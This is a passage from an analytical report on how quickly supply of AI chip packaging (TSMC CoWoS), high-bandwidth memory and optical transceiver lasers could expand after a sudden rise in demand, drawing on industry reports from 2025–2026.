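| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | SemiWiki | about 160% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | SemiWiki, TrendForce | about 85% |
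| 2026, earlier estimates | 90,000–110,000 | SemiWiki, DIGITIMES | about 45% |
| 2026, mid-year estimates | 120,000–140,000 | Investors in *Economic Daily News* | about 85% |
| 2027, reported target | 200,000 or more | Equipment makers in DIGITIMES | about 55% or more |

The growth rates are calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, and the 2027 rate uses a base of 130,000 wafers a month. On the mid-2026 estimates, capacity rose about ninefold in three years, doubling roughly every 11 months. Percentage growth is falling, but TSMC is adding more capacity each year. It added around 23,000 wafers a month in 2024, 33,000 in 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and its 2027 target would add another 70,000.

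TSMC's statements about growth allow a rough check of these estimates. The company has said that capacity had nearly doubled in each of the previous three years. In May 2026 it forecast average growth of more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, which compounds to about nineteenfold. If capacity reaches 200,000 in 2027, it would have been a little over 10,000 in 2022, which fits the estimate for the end of 2023.

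Reported figures for later dates vary more. DIGITIMES reported that optimists expected 240,000 to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which draws on the Taiwanese site TechNews, gives 260,000 as TSMC's plan for 2028.

### How quickly surprise demand became capacity

Forecasts made before the latest rise in demand show how far packaging can expand. In June 2025 DIGITIMES expected TSMC to reach 88,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. It thought a shortage that year fairly unlikely, partly because it expected US export restrictions to cut sales to China. If TSMC reaches 130,000 by then, it will have beaten that forecast by almost half. DIGITIMES is an outsider and may have been too cautious, but Eastmoney reported that TSMC's suppliers had also heard of a plan for 110,000, which 130,000 would exceed by nearly a fifth. TSMC had far less room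 to increase its processor output when Google asked for more wafers in late 2025.

One reason for the difference is that packaging lines, as TrendForce reports, do not need EUV machines. Packaging is also a fairly small part of TSMC's spending. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Wendell Huang set the year's capital budget at $60–64 billion, with 10 to 20 percent for packaging, testing, mask making and other items. That is $6–13 billion, compared with more than $40 billion for advanced processes.

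New packaging equipment takes most of a year to arrive. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives lead times of at least seven to nine months from order to shipment. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put them at up to eight months. Neither figure includes installing the machines or bringing them up to speed. If a chipmaker ordered machines after a jump in December 2026, they would ship between July and September 2027. Packaging takes another eight weeks, so the first extra chips would appear between September and November, even if installation took no time.

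That schedule assumes a building with room for the machines. Packaging plants are probably quicker to build than chip factories, though there is little direct evidence. Most of the rapid growth since 2023 must have come from buildings that TSMC already had or had started early. By August 2026 it was running ten packaging plants, and suppliers told DIGITIMES that crews were working around the clock on nearly all of its new sites. In July TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, some of it for packaging, though Wei said the schedule there would depend on the market.

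The pace of construction is straining suppliers. Cliff Hou, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, said the company's demand for equipment of all kinds rose 90 percent between the end of 2025 and July 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026). Before the current expansion, TSMC had only four or five factories under construction at a time. In July the company told investors that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. By October, according to 张, it acknowledged that equipment was in short supply but stressed that it had planned ahead with its suppliers.

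Substrate production may be harder to expand than the packaging lines themselves. A substrate has a core stiffened with woven glass cloth, covered by layers of copper wiring and an insulating film called ABF. Larger AI packages need larger substrates with more layers, made of materials that expand less when heated. S.C. Chien, chairman of the Taiwanese substrate maker Unimicron, described severe capacity constraints in September 2026 and said that key tools and materials, including ABF, came largely from small and medium-sized Japanese companies. Chien benefits if substrates seem scarce, but Jun He, who speaks for a buyer, also expected ABF substrates to stay tight for the next few years. Small suppliers with specialized products can be slow to expand, much like the makers of optics for lithography machines.

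### Does packaging still limit output?

Reports from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether supply is catching up with demand. In June, the investors quoted by *Economic Daily News* estimated that supply fell about 20 percent short of demand and expected the gap to shrink to about 10 percent by the end of the year. A month later, Wei described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*) and said the shortage was limiting customers' growth. In August, Jun He said TSMC had not fully met demand but was "getting very close". Chen still found CoWoS in short supply in September, and in October Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC was considering raising its price by as much as 20 percent. TSMC has not confirmed the increase, but a company with idle packaging lines would be unlikely to consider one.

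These statements can be reconciled. A shortage of 10 percent is small compared with those of 2023 and 2024, but it still leaves some customers without enough packaging, and Wei was speaking on their behalf. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) argues that the main bottleneck moved from packaging to high-bandwidth memory during the first half of 2026. Its evidence that packaging has eased is the same investors' estimate, so it adds no independent support. Epoch AI had already dated the change to 2025 on other grounds. In late 2026, packaging probably constrains some customers and comes close to constraining the rest. Clearing the whole backlog would raise output by about a ninth at most.

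Whether packaging supply meets demand in 2027 depends on firms other than TSMC. Morgan Stanley, as reported by Wallstreetcn, expected the main customers to need 1.38 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2.68 million in 2027. Investors cited by TrendForce put TSMC's output at about 1.3 million and 2 million, which would leave it about 6 percent short in 2026 and 25 percent short in 2027. Outside packaging firms are adding lines for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 to 720,000 a year, roughly enough to fill the 2027 gap if the lines ran full all year. Demand forecasts partly reflect what customers think they can get, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that the industry is building for the growth it expects, with little spare capacity for an unexpected rise in demand.

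AI companies can take processor wafers from other products, but they could not take much packaging capacity this way. Nearly all high-end AI chips use CoWoS, and the other users include central processors and network chips that go into the same data centers. A sudden AI advance would mostly change which AI company got the capacity. Chen and Chen reported in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* (December 2025) that Nvidia had reserved more than half of CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027. A developer that relied on Google's chips would have to wait for new lines or persuade another customer to give up its place.

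### Other ways to package a chip

Intel offers the most established alternative, EMIB. It embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, under the edges where dies meet, instead of covering the whole area with an interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, can already support packages more than six times the size of a *reticle*, the largest area (about 860 square millimeters) that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Intel plans to support more than eight reticles during 2026 and more than twelve by 2028. TSMC was producing packages of about five reticles in volume in 2026 and planned 14 for 2028. In October, TSMC's Wei doubted that any other company could match even the five-reticle packages in volume production. He has an interest in customers believing that, but Intel's figures do not contradict him, because they describe the package sizes its technology allows and not how many packages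 it can make.

Wei also said that TSMC welcomed "additional flexibility in the market", according to TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel’s EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026). TSMC stands to gain from this flexibility because it makes most of the processor dies that Intel would package and can sell more wafers if packaging is easier to get.

Outside packaging firms can also add capacity. Taiwan's ASE, which is the largest, and the American company Amkor take on work that TSMC can't handle, and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC is also expanding. By the investors' estimate, their new lines would bring the industry's total to nearly 200,000 wafers a month in 2026. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, expected the outside packaging business to grow 15 percent in 2026 and credited much of ASE's momentum to the CoWoS shortage.

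Switching to another supplier is slow, however. The materials in a package expand at different rates when they heat up, so a customer has to check that its combination of dies, memory and substrate survives. TSMC plans to publish the conditions for a new package six quarters before mass production and to settle the limits for testing it a year before. If Intel and ASE need similar preparation, a chip designed for CoWoS could not move to their lines within a few months of a jump. A company that had already qualified its chip with two suppliers could switch much sooner.

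In the longer term, TSMC plans to replace round wafers with rectangular panels, in a process called CoPoS. Large rectangular packages fit together on a panel with less wasted area than on a round wafer. A square package of 14 reticles would be about 110 millimeters on a side, and only three would fit on a 300-millimeter wafer, covering about half its area.

TSMC set up a research line for panels in 2025 and aims to begin pilot production in mid-2027. TrendForce expects Nvidia's Feynman chips to be the first to use the process, with full-scale production between 2028 and 2029. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that TSMC was speeding up the work. In September, however, TrendForce still expected CoWoS-L to remain the main way of packaging AI chips through 2028, according to research listed by the trade site I-Connect007. Panels could therefore add little to the supply of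 AI chips in the first two years after a jump in December 2026.

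## How fast can the supply of high-bandwidth memory grow?

Every AI chip that goes through a packaging line needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix had 58 percent of HBM sales in early 2026, and Samsung and Micron had 21 percent each, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). These companies can probably make more HBM within about half a year by making less ordinary memory. Filling an empty cleanroom with newly ordered machines takes more than a year, and building a new factory takes two to four years or longer.

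### How companies make HBM

HBM is a kind of DRAM, the memory in which a computer holds the data it is working on. Production starts much as it does for a laptop's memory, with a factory building billions of storage cells on a silicon wafer. For HBM, the factory also etches microscopic holes through the silicon and fills them with metal, so data and power can travel straight up and down a stack. Machines then thin the wafer, cut it into dies and stack eight or twelve working dies on a base die, which handles communication with the processor. SK Hynix fills the gaps between layers with a liquid that hardens to protect the circuits and help carry heat away. The company describes its process in *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the prospectus for its US share sale.

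After the manufacturer tests the finished stack, a chip designer such as Nvidia checks that the memory works with its processor before buying in volume. A manufacturer with idle machines but no approved product therefore can't help in a shortage.

Making a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as making a gigabyte of DDR5, the standard memory in new PCs and servers, according to chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra in Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). This is partly because HBM's vertical connections and wide data interface take up space that would otherwise hold storage cells. Stacking also wastes good dies, because they are usually lost when the stack they are in fails. If each of twelve layers had a 99 percent chance of surviving assembly, only about 89 percent of stacks would work.

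The ratio rises with each generation, and a new generation now arrives almost every year. SK Hynix brought HBM3E to market in 2024, HBM4 followed in 2026, and Micron plans to start increasing production of HBM4E in 2027. With each new generation, part of the production ramp-up has to start again, because engineers have to find and fix new causes of failure and customers have to approve the new product. SK Hynix warns that the share of working chips is typically low when it first applies a new technology.

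The delay can shrink with practice. Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips in March 2026 and was increasing output about twice as fast as it had for twelve-layer HBM3E, according to S&P Global (2026). SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the last quarter of the year. Existing production remains useful because older chips still use older stacks, but developing a new generation occupies some of the engineers and machines that could be making more memory.

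### Where the supply goes

Epoch AI estimates that four American chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, took nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. China had been a major buyer until new US export controls cut it off. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024, presumably to beat the controls. The controls freed up memory for the American designers, who used it up within months, partly because they were putting more on each chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200.

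Memory has also become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI multiplied each component's estimated cost by the number of chips produced and found that memory's share of component spending rose from 52 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. If all the cost estimates are off in the least favorable directions, the share in late 2025 could be as low as 54 percent or as high as 73 percent. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion in a year, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

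Buyers reserve high-bandwidth memory (HBM) well in advance. By December 2025 Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026, and SK Hynix had finished similar talks with its main customers in October. Micron expected the HBM market to grow by roughly 40 percent a year, from about $35 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. It had previously forecast that the market would reach $100 billion two years later. Because the forecast is in dollars, it includes price increases, and the quantity of memory may grow more slowly. TSMC's packaging capacity, by contrast, grew by around 85 percent in 2026, according to mid-year estimates.

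### Taking wafers from ordinary memory

The fastest way to make more HBM is to make less ordinary DRAM. Ordinary DRAM is still most of the memory produced, so shifting even a small share of its production could increase HBM supply a great deal. Gartner, a market research firm that SK Hynix cites, put 2025 sales at $33 billion for HBM and $143 billion for all DRAM, and estimated that HBM cost more than five times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. Those figures imply that HBM was about 6 percent of the gigabytes sold. If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, HBM used about 15 percent of DRAM wafers.

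On that estimate, moving a tenth of the remaining wafers to HBM would have raised its output by more than half. The gain would be smaller in late 2026, since manufacturers have already moved more of their production to HBM. It also depends on having enough machines for stacking and testing, and production lines modern enough to make the dies. SK Hynix makes some of its DRAM in Wuxi, China, where it needs a US government license, granted one year at a time, to bring in American equipment.

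Existing factories have little spare capacity, since SK Hynix runs its own around the clock at full capacity. HBM also takes longer to make than ordinary memory because it needs extra steps on the wafer, plus stacking and testing. Making new stacks would probably take about half a year, not counting the packaging that joins them to processors.

Memory makers may no longer earn more by shifting wafers to HBM. In 2025, HBM sold for about five times as much per gigabyte as ordinary memory and used three times the wafers, so a wafer of HBM brought in roughly 1.7 times as much money. Ordinary memory then became much more expensive, and in March 2026 Gartner forecast that its average price in the second quarter would be almost three times the price a year earlier. HBM prices were also rising, but even a 50 percent increase would leave HBM at about two and a half times the price of ordinary memory,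 too little to make up for the extra wafers. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it fits SK Hynix's results for the third quarter of 2026, when sales of DDR5 for servers drove much of its growth. After a jump, AI companies would have to outbid buyers of ordinary memory who were already paying record prices.

AI buyers would also be competing with their own demand for ordinary memory. AI servers need it for their central processors, and systems in which AI carries out long tasks use more of it. Gartner expects businesses and data centers to account for 52 percent of spending on all types of memory in 2027, up from 43 percent in 2025. As AI uses more of the ordinary memory, less remains to divert from consumers.

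The shift to HBM is already affecting consumers. Micron warned in December 2025 that short supplies might reduce PC shipments, and makers of phones, PCs and game consoles were finding it harder to avoid raising prices (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). In June 2026 buyers of products containing ordinary DRAM sued all three manufacturers in California. They allege that the companies coordinated their move to HBM and used it as an excuse to cut production of older memory (Saleem, 2026, *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity*). The court has not yet ruled on these claims, but another large shift after a jump would invite more lawsuits and political pressure.

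### New factories

The memory makers can avoid that trade-off only by building more capacity. The table lists the main projects, with Micron's dates as of December 2025 and the others as of mid to late 2026.

| Project | Construction begins | Cleanroom opens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju, Korea | | October 2025 | First wafers started in early 2026, full capacity by the end of 2026 |
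| SK Hynix Yongin, Korea, first of six cleanrooms in the first factory | February 2025 | February 2027 | Full-scale operation during 2027 |
| SK Hynix Yongin, other five cleanrooms | | End of 2030 | |
| SK Hynix P&T7, Cheongju (packaging) | April 2026 | End of 2027 | |
| SK Hynix Indiana (packaging) | | Second half of 2028 | Volume production in the third quarter of 2029 |
| Micron Idaho, first factory | | | First wafers in mid-2027 |
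| Micron Idaho, second factory | 2026 | | Operational by the end of 2028 |
| Micron New York, first factory | Early 2026 | | 2030 or later |

After its cleanroom opened, M15X needed three to five months to start its first wafers, and it will need about 14 months to reach full capacity. If Yongin's first cleanroom follows the same pattern, it will reach full output around the spring of 2028, although Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) puts full-scale operation in 2027. Both projects ordered their equipment long ago. SK Hynix says the wait for machines is more than a year when demand is high, so a company that ordered them after a jump in December 2026 might not receive them until early 2028.

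The Indiana plant will only stack and package memory, so the wafers must come from elsewhere. Even so, it will take more than four and a half years from the December 2024 announcement to reach volume production, about as long as TSMC's processor factories in Arizona. P&T7, a plant for similar work in Korea, is due to take about 20 months from groundbreaking to the opening of its cleanroom.

SK Hynix announced a much larger plan on June 29, 2026. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) puts the total at 1,100 trillion won, or about $710 billion, over the coming decades. Of that, 600 trillion is for the Yongin site, where the first cleanroom in the fourth and last factory should now open by 2033. Another 400 trillion would go to a new site in southwestern Korea that has no opening date. The board had approved only 31 trillion won for Yongin by early July. In August,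 it approved another 54 trillion for investments through 2031.

The acceleration matters much less in the near term. Although SK Hynix moved the whole Yongin schedule forward by 12 years, Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that the first cleanroom moved only from May to February 2027. Micron likewise brought forward its first Idaho factory by at most a few months. Both companies had a strong reason to hurry, because customers wanted more memory than the companies could make. Companies seem to save only months by hurrying a factory already under construction, and years by starting later factories sooner.

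Samsung plans a large memory site in southwestern Korea too. Saleem, citing a Bank of America analysis, reported that the foundations for the new sites there would take about five years, followed by three or four years for cleanrooms and equipment. Five years seems long for foundations, since the first cleanroom at Yongin took two years to prepare, and it presumably includes preparing the land, water and power. In any case, these sites are unlikely to produce memory this decade.

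### Shortage or glut?

SK Hynix has repeatedly extended its forecast of the shortage. In October 2025 it expected HBM to stay scarce through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). By August 2026 its chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, expected a shortage of memory in general until the end of 2030. He saw no clear sign of a downturn and thought any slowdown would be moderate. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said that the company's plan to double its wafer capacity in five years would do little to shorten the shortage, according to Tom's Hardware. Memory sellers benefit when customers believe such forecasts, because those customers then sign long contracts at high prices.

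Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported in July that a rally in memory stocks had stalled because investors worried that spending on AI data centers might push the DRAM market back into oversupply. By late October SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, which Ganglani attributes to fears that AI spending would slow.

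Bank of America thought investors were taking the expansion plans too literally. It estimated that Korea's memory wafer capacity would grow by less than 10 percent a year once companies closed or converted older plants. SK Hynix's target of doubling in five years would require about 15 percent a year. TechNews' *實際產能僅計畫 1/6？* (2026) reports that the bank also expected SK Hynix to add only about a sixth of its planned new capacity by 2028, but Saleem's article credits that figure to a Taiwanese industry insider.

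A sixth is plausible because the first Yongin factory has six cleanrooms, and SK Hynix's schedule lists an opening date before the end of 2030 for only one of them. Most of the memory that companies could sell in 2028 will come from factories already running or under construction, so supply is fairly predictable. If a glut arrives by 2028, a fall in demand is the more likely cause.

Demand is much harder to predict. SK Hynix told investors that customers may be ordering more than they need because they fear shortages. It also named a technical risk in TurboQuant, a method Google unveiled in March 2026 that compresses the data AI models hold in memory and might let the same chips handle much more work. A capability jump could therefore raise or lower demand for memory, depending on whether it brought new abilities or cut the memory needed per answer.

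### Why memory makers hesitate, and what prepayment changes

Memory makers have often built too much. A factory takes years to build, so companies tend to order one when prices are high and open it after demand has weakened. Their competitors do the same, and prices collapse. After strong demand in 2021 and early 2022, memory prices fell, and SK Hynix lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023. An earlier glut was worse for the company, then called Hyundai Electronics Industries. In 2001, falling prices forced it into a restructuring in which creditors canceled some of its debts and exchanged others for shares. They did not sell their remaining stake until 2012.

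This history still affects investment. SK Hynix aims to spend about a third of its sales on factories and equipment, averaged over three years. Based on its reported sales and planned spending, the figure for 2024 to 2026 is closer to a fifth, or less once the last quarter's sales are included, because revenue has grown faster than spending. The shortage of finished cleanrooms explains some of the gap, but the company also reserves the right to delay projects if the market weakens. Micron raised its planned spending for its 2026 financial year from $20 billion in December to about $27 billion in June, slightly less than analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026).

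AI companies have tried to overcome this reluctance by taking on some of the risk. According to Epoch AI, major customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even EUV machines. SK Hynix has also signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, a considerable change for an industry that usually settles quantities and prices at the time of purchase. The agreements typically last five years, and prices can move only within an agreed range. Together they cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028.

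Who bears the loss if demand falls matters more than the money itself. SK Hynix had 54 trillion won in cash and short-term investments in March 2026, and it raised $26.5 billion more in its US share sale, according to Fortune (2026). In October it announced plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, compared with the at least 40 trillion it would spend on capacity that year. SK Hynix can therefore afford more factories, but if a customer pays for a production line in advance, the company no longer bears the whole loss when the line stands idle.

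A purchase agreement protects a supplier less, because it may expire early in a factory's life. If a customer signed a five-year agreement after a jump in December 2026, and SK Hynix immediately broke ground on a new factory, the first memory might come out in 2029. The agreement would then cover less than three years of production. SK Hynix still runs a factory that it opened in 2005, so the new one could operate long after the agreement ended. To persuade a cautious supplier to build for a sudden rise in demand, customers would need to pay for much of the factory up front or commit for much longer than five years.

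## Do optical links limit how many AI chips can work together?

A rack of AI chips can do useful work without optical links to other racks. Large training runs and the largest models need many more chips, which exchange data over optical fiber, and the lasers that send this data are scarce. Lumentum, which makes many of them, said in October 2026 that it had sold all its output until early 2029. The shortage slows the growth of very large clusters but hardly affects how many small, separate copies of a model can run.

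### Why chips exchange data

When thousands of chips train one model, each works on a share of the task and then needs the others' results before it can go on. Suppose a training step takes 0.8 seconds of calculation and 0.2 seconds of data exchange. If the links run at half speed, the step takes 1.2 seconds instead of one, and the whole cluster does 17 percent less work. Engineers can hide part of this delay by exchanging data while the chips calculate. A single faulty link can also hold up every chip that is waiting for it, as Venkat (2026), in *The Backbone of AI Infrastructure*, points out. (Venkat is a senior vice president at Lumentum.)

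Answering questions can also take many chips, because a model too big for one chip's memory has to be split.

Copper cables usually suffice within a rack. They are cheap and need no laser, but their signal fades with distance, and faster at higher speeds. At the speeds of the newest AI chips, a plain copper cable works over only a meter or two. Light in a glass fiber can cross a building with little loss, so most links between racks are optical.

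### Inside a transceiver

An *optical transceiver* is a finger-sized module that plugs into a server or a network switch and converts electrical signals to light and back. Each link needs one at each end. The electrical signal weakens as it crosses the circuit board, so a signal processor first restores it. The module then divides the data into lanes, commonly eight. Eight lanes at 100 gigabits a second each make an 800-gigabit module, and eight at 200 make a 1.6-terabit one.

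A laser supplies infrared light for the lanes, and a modulator varies the light's brightness to represent the data. The fiber carries the light to the other end, where a detector turns it back into an electric current and a second signal processor corrects errors.

The laser is the hardest part to get. Silicon emits light very poorly, so manufacturers make these lasers from indium phosphide, a crystal that is more brittle than silicon and comes in smaller wafers. They deposit thin layers on the wafer in reactors, then etch it and cut it into tiny chips.

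Two types of laser can do this work. A *modulated laser* (EML) combines the laser and the modulator on one piece of indium phosphide, and each lane needs its own. A *continuous laser* shines steadily, and a separate silicon chip modulates its light, an approach called silicon photonics. One continuous laser can typically feed two or four lanes, so an eight-lane module needs two to four of them instead of eight modulated lasers.

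On Lumentum's August 2026 earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, chief executive Michael Hurlston said he expects continuous lasers to take a large share of 1.6-terabit modules and modulated lasers to regain share in the next generation, at 3.2 terabits. Wupen Yuen, who runs the company's business units, added that customers were choosing whichever type they could get. That flexibility helps less than it might, because both types need indium phosphide and Lumentum is preparing its newest machines in Japan to make either one, so making more continuous lasers on those machines means making fewer modulated ones.

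### How large is the shortage?

Transceiver production has grown quickly. According to an April 2026 forecast by the market research firm LightCounting, cited by Venkat, the market for Ethernet transceivers, the most common kind, grew 93 percent in 2024 and 82 percent in 2025, and was expected to grow another 65 percent in 2026. That would make it nearly six times as large in three years. Even so, LightCounting found that demand exceeded supply by 30 to 50 percent because manufacturers could not make enough laser chips, which leaves about a quarter to a third of demand unmet.

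Lumentum's own estimates were similar at first. In March 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum CEO* (2026) reported that the company was 25 to 30 percent behind demand even at full capacity. *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight*, by the chip analysis firm TechInsights, gives roughly the same figure for 2025 and adds that Lumentum had to ration lasers among its main customers. By October the gap was wider. Hurlston told Bloomberg that about 70 percent of demand for some products would go unmet into 2027, and 30 percent for others in 2028, according to 张's *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年，部分产品需求缺口达70%*.

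The date until which the companies have sold their output also moved during 2026.

| When | Company | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Lumentum | Long-term contracts cover all modulated lasers until the end of 2027 |
| March 2026 | Lumentum | Sold out until the end of 2027 |
| April 2026 | Lumentum | Will have sold all of 2028 "within two quarters" |
| August 2026 | Coherent | Orders extend into 2028 |
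| October 2026 | Lumentum | Sold out until early 2029 |

The first of these dates comes from StatementDog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* and the April one from Malik (2026), in *Lumentum Stock Set For Fresh Peak*. The date for Coherent, Lumentum's main American rival, comes from 东方财富网's *光通信景气爆棚！Coherent季度营收首破20亿美元 订单已排至2028年* (2026). Lumentum's queue grew from about 21 months in March to at least 27 months in October, so customers were booking future output faster than Lumentum was delivering it, and Hurlston's April forecast proved accurate.

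A company that has sold out until 2029 can still deliver every month to customers with contracts, so these dates are not lead times. After a jump in December 2026, a cloud company with a large contract would keep receiving lasers, while a newcomer might have to buy from someone already in the queue.

There is less public evidence on optical links than on chips or power transformers. TSMC and ASML publish their expansion plans, and Epoch AI estimates the supply of chip components quarter by quarter. Most of the public numbers on lasers come from Lumentum, which can charge more when customers expect a shortage. Customers may also order the same lasers from two suppliers, which would inflate the unmet demand that both report. But LightCounting and TechInsights, which do not sell lasers, also found a substantial shortage.

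### How quickly can laser makers expand?

Existing plants can sometimes add output within months. Early in 2026 Lumentum was partway through a plan to raise its indium phosphide capacity by 40 percent over three quarters, and it completed more than half of the increase in a single quarter. It also expected to make over 50 percent more modulated lasers in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Hurlston said in October that Lumentum's main plant near Tokyo had increased its capacity twelvefold in two years. That is hard to reconcile with Venkat's figure for the whole company, whose shipments of modulated lasers grew a little more than eightfold in six years. The plant may have started from a very low level, or Hurlston may have been counting other products too.

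Adding a plant takes years, even with a finished building and an experienced workforce. In March 2026 Lumentum announced that it would convert a factory in Greensboro, North Carolina, which it had bought from the chipmaker Qorvo. The factory was already running, but it made chips from gallium arsenide, a different crystal. Hurlston expects the first revenue from lasers made there in early 2028 and full output between the end of 2028 and 2029. Venkat dates the ramp to mid-2028, which is consistent because a few early sales would come before large volumes. On Hurlston's dates, the conversion would take about two years to reach first sales and close to three to reach full output.

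Hurlston said new capacity in general takes three to five years. 第一财经's *美国光通信龙头Lumentum产能告急 2029年初产能已售罄* (2026) links to another report that gives a construction time of one to three years for current expansion projects in the optical supply chain. The shorter estimate probably reflects extensions of existing plants and simpler products, and it may leave out the time needed to ramp up production.

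Part of the delay comes from testing. Manufacturers run new lasers hot and at high current to find the ones that would fail early, a process called *burn-in*. A new design also has to pass longer reliability tests, which often last 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks) or more. Customers then test it in their own modules. Laser makers rarely say how long this approval takes, but customers have reason to be careful. Hurlston said that Lumentum's lasers vary little from one to the next and that customers therefore get more working transceivers out of each batch. A second supplier's lasers might work but leave the customer with more rejected transceivers.

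Raw wafers can also become a constraint. In spring 2026 Lumentum thought it had enough indium phosphide wafers. By August it had signed an additional supply deal with the wafer maker AXT because demand was rising, and Hurlston warned that even this might not be enough "a quarter or two from now".

Chip buyers have paid to get ahead in this queue. James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, reports that Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, which together hold most of the world's capacity for indium phosphide lasers. In a non-exclusive deal, Nvidia also promised Lumentum purchases worth billions of dollars and received rights to some of its future capacity. Converge Digest's *lumentum revenue soars 90 as ai data center optics drive record quarter* reports that Lumentum has negotiated other contracts with prepayments and "take-or-pay"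 terms, which oblige a customer to pay even if it no longer wants the goods. The large cloud companies have also offered to help pay for new plants.

This money makes expansion safer for the laser makers, much as prepayment does for memory makers. Coherent had revenue of $2.05 billion in the quarter ending June 2026 (李, *光通信巨头Coherent业绩与指引全面超预期，称新财年需求异常强劲，盘后仍跳水*). It now expects quarterly revenue to reach $4 billion by its 2028 financial year, which ends in June 2028 (Ehsan, 2026, *Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter*). That would roughly double its sales in two years, partly through factories it is still expanding.

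New competitors could also add supply. An analyst on Lumentum's August call said that Chinese companies were bringing new indium phosphide plants online. Hurlston replied that some of these suppliers had yet to deliver anything and that he had seen no effect on his sales. He has an obvious interest in that view, but a new supplier would still have to pass the same tests before customers could rely on it.

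### Does co-packaged optics help?

An ordinary transceiver sits at the edge of a switch, and the electrical signal must cross the circuit board to reach it. *Co-packaged optics* puts the conversion to light in the same package as the switch chip or AI processor. This shortens the electrical path to a few millimeters or centimeters, so the system wastes less power and needs much less signal processing. Near-packaged optics is an intermediate design that puts the optical parts on the circuit board right beside the processor. One such unit carries 6.4 terabits a second, as much as four of the newest pluggable modules.

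The laser usually stays outside the package, because heat shortens its life and technicians need to be able to replace it. A single external laser lights several lanes, so it has to be much more powerful. Lumentum's high-power model produces 400 milliwatts, compared with 120 or 150 for the lasers it sells to be built into near-packaged units.

So far, the change has moved the shortage to these high-power lasers. On the August call Hurlston said the gap between supply and demand for modulated lasers had stayed about the same, while for high-power lasers Lumentum was "way behind". Yuen said production was growing on schedule but demand had grown faster. Lumentum expects unit sales of its most powerful lasers to more than triple every year between 2025 and 2030, a more than 243-fold increase. The starting volume was tiny, but few factories of any kind have grown that fast. In November the company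 announced a second large order for co-packaged or near-packaged systems, with purchase commitments of over $5 billion (24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026)).

Co-packaging also creates new uses for lasers. Today copper connects the closely linked group of chips inside a rack. Lumentum's largest customer for co-packaged optics plans to extend such groups across several racks from 2028, using optical links. Near-packaged and co-packaged systems need new processors and racks because, as Yuen said, customers are not fitting them to existing chips. If a jump came in December 2026, these systems could do little to relieve the shortage before 2028. Co-packaging might eventually reduce the indium phosphide needed per bit, if each powerful laser can feed enough lanes, but there is little public data on this. It would also increase demand for advanced packaging, which is already in short supply.

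### Which uses a shortage restricts

A larger cluster needs more optical links per chip. Suppose every switch has 64 ports, every chip has one network connection and every link is optical. One switch can join 64 chips. To join more, the builder connects half of each switch's ports to chips and the other half to a second level of switches, which raises the limit to 64 × 32, or 2,048 chips. A third level raises it to 65,536. Each level adds one link per chip, with a transceiver at each end and eight modulated lasers in each transceiver.

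| Levels of switches | Most chips in one cluster | Transceivers per chip | Modulated lasers per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 6 | 48 |

A full three-level cluster would need about 3.1 million lasers. The same chips in 32 separate clusters of 2,048 would need about 2.1 million, so a company that could get only two thirds of the lasers could still use every chip, though not all on one task. Real networks differ because builders use copper for some short links, newer switches have more ports, and continuous lasers cut the count by half or more. A builder short of parts can also install fewer links at the upper levels and accept slower exchanges between distant chips.

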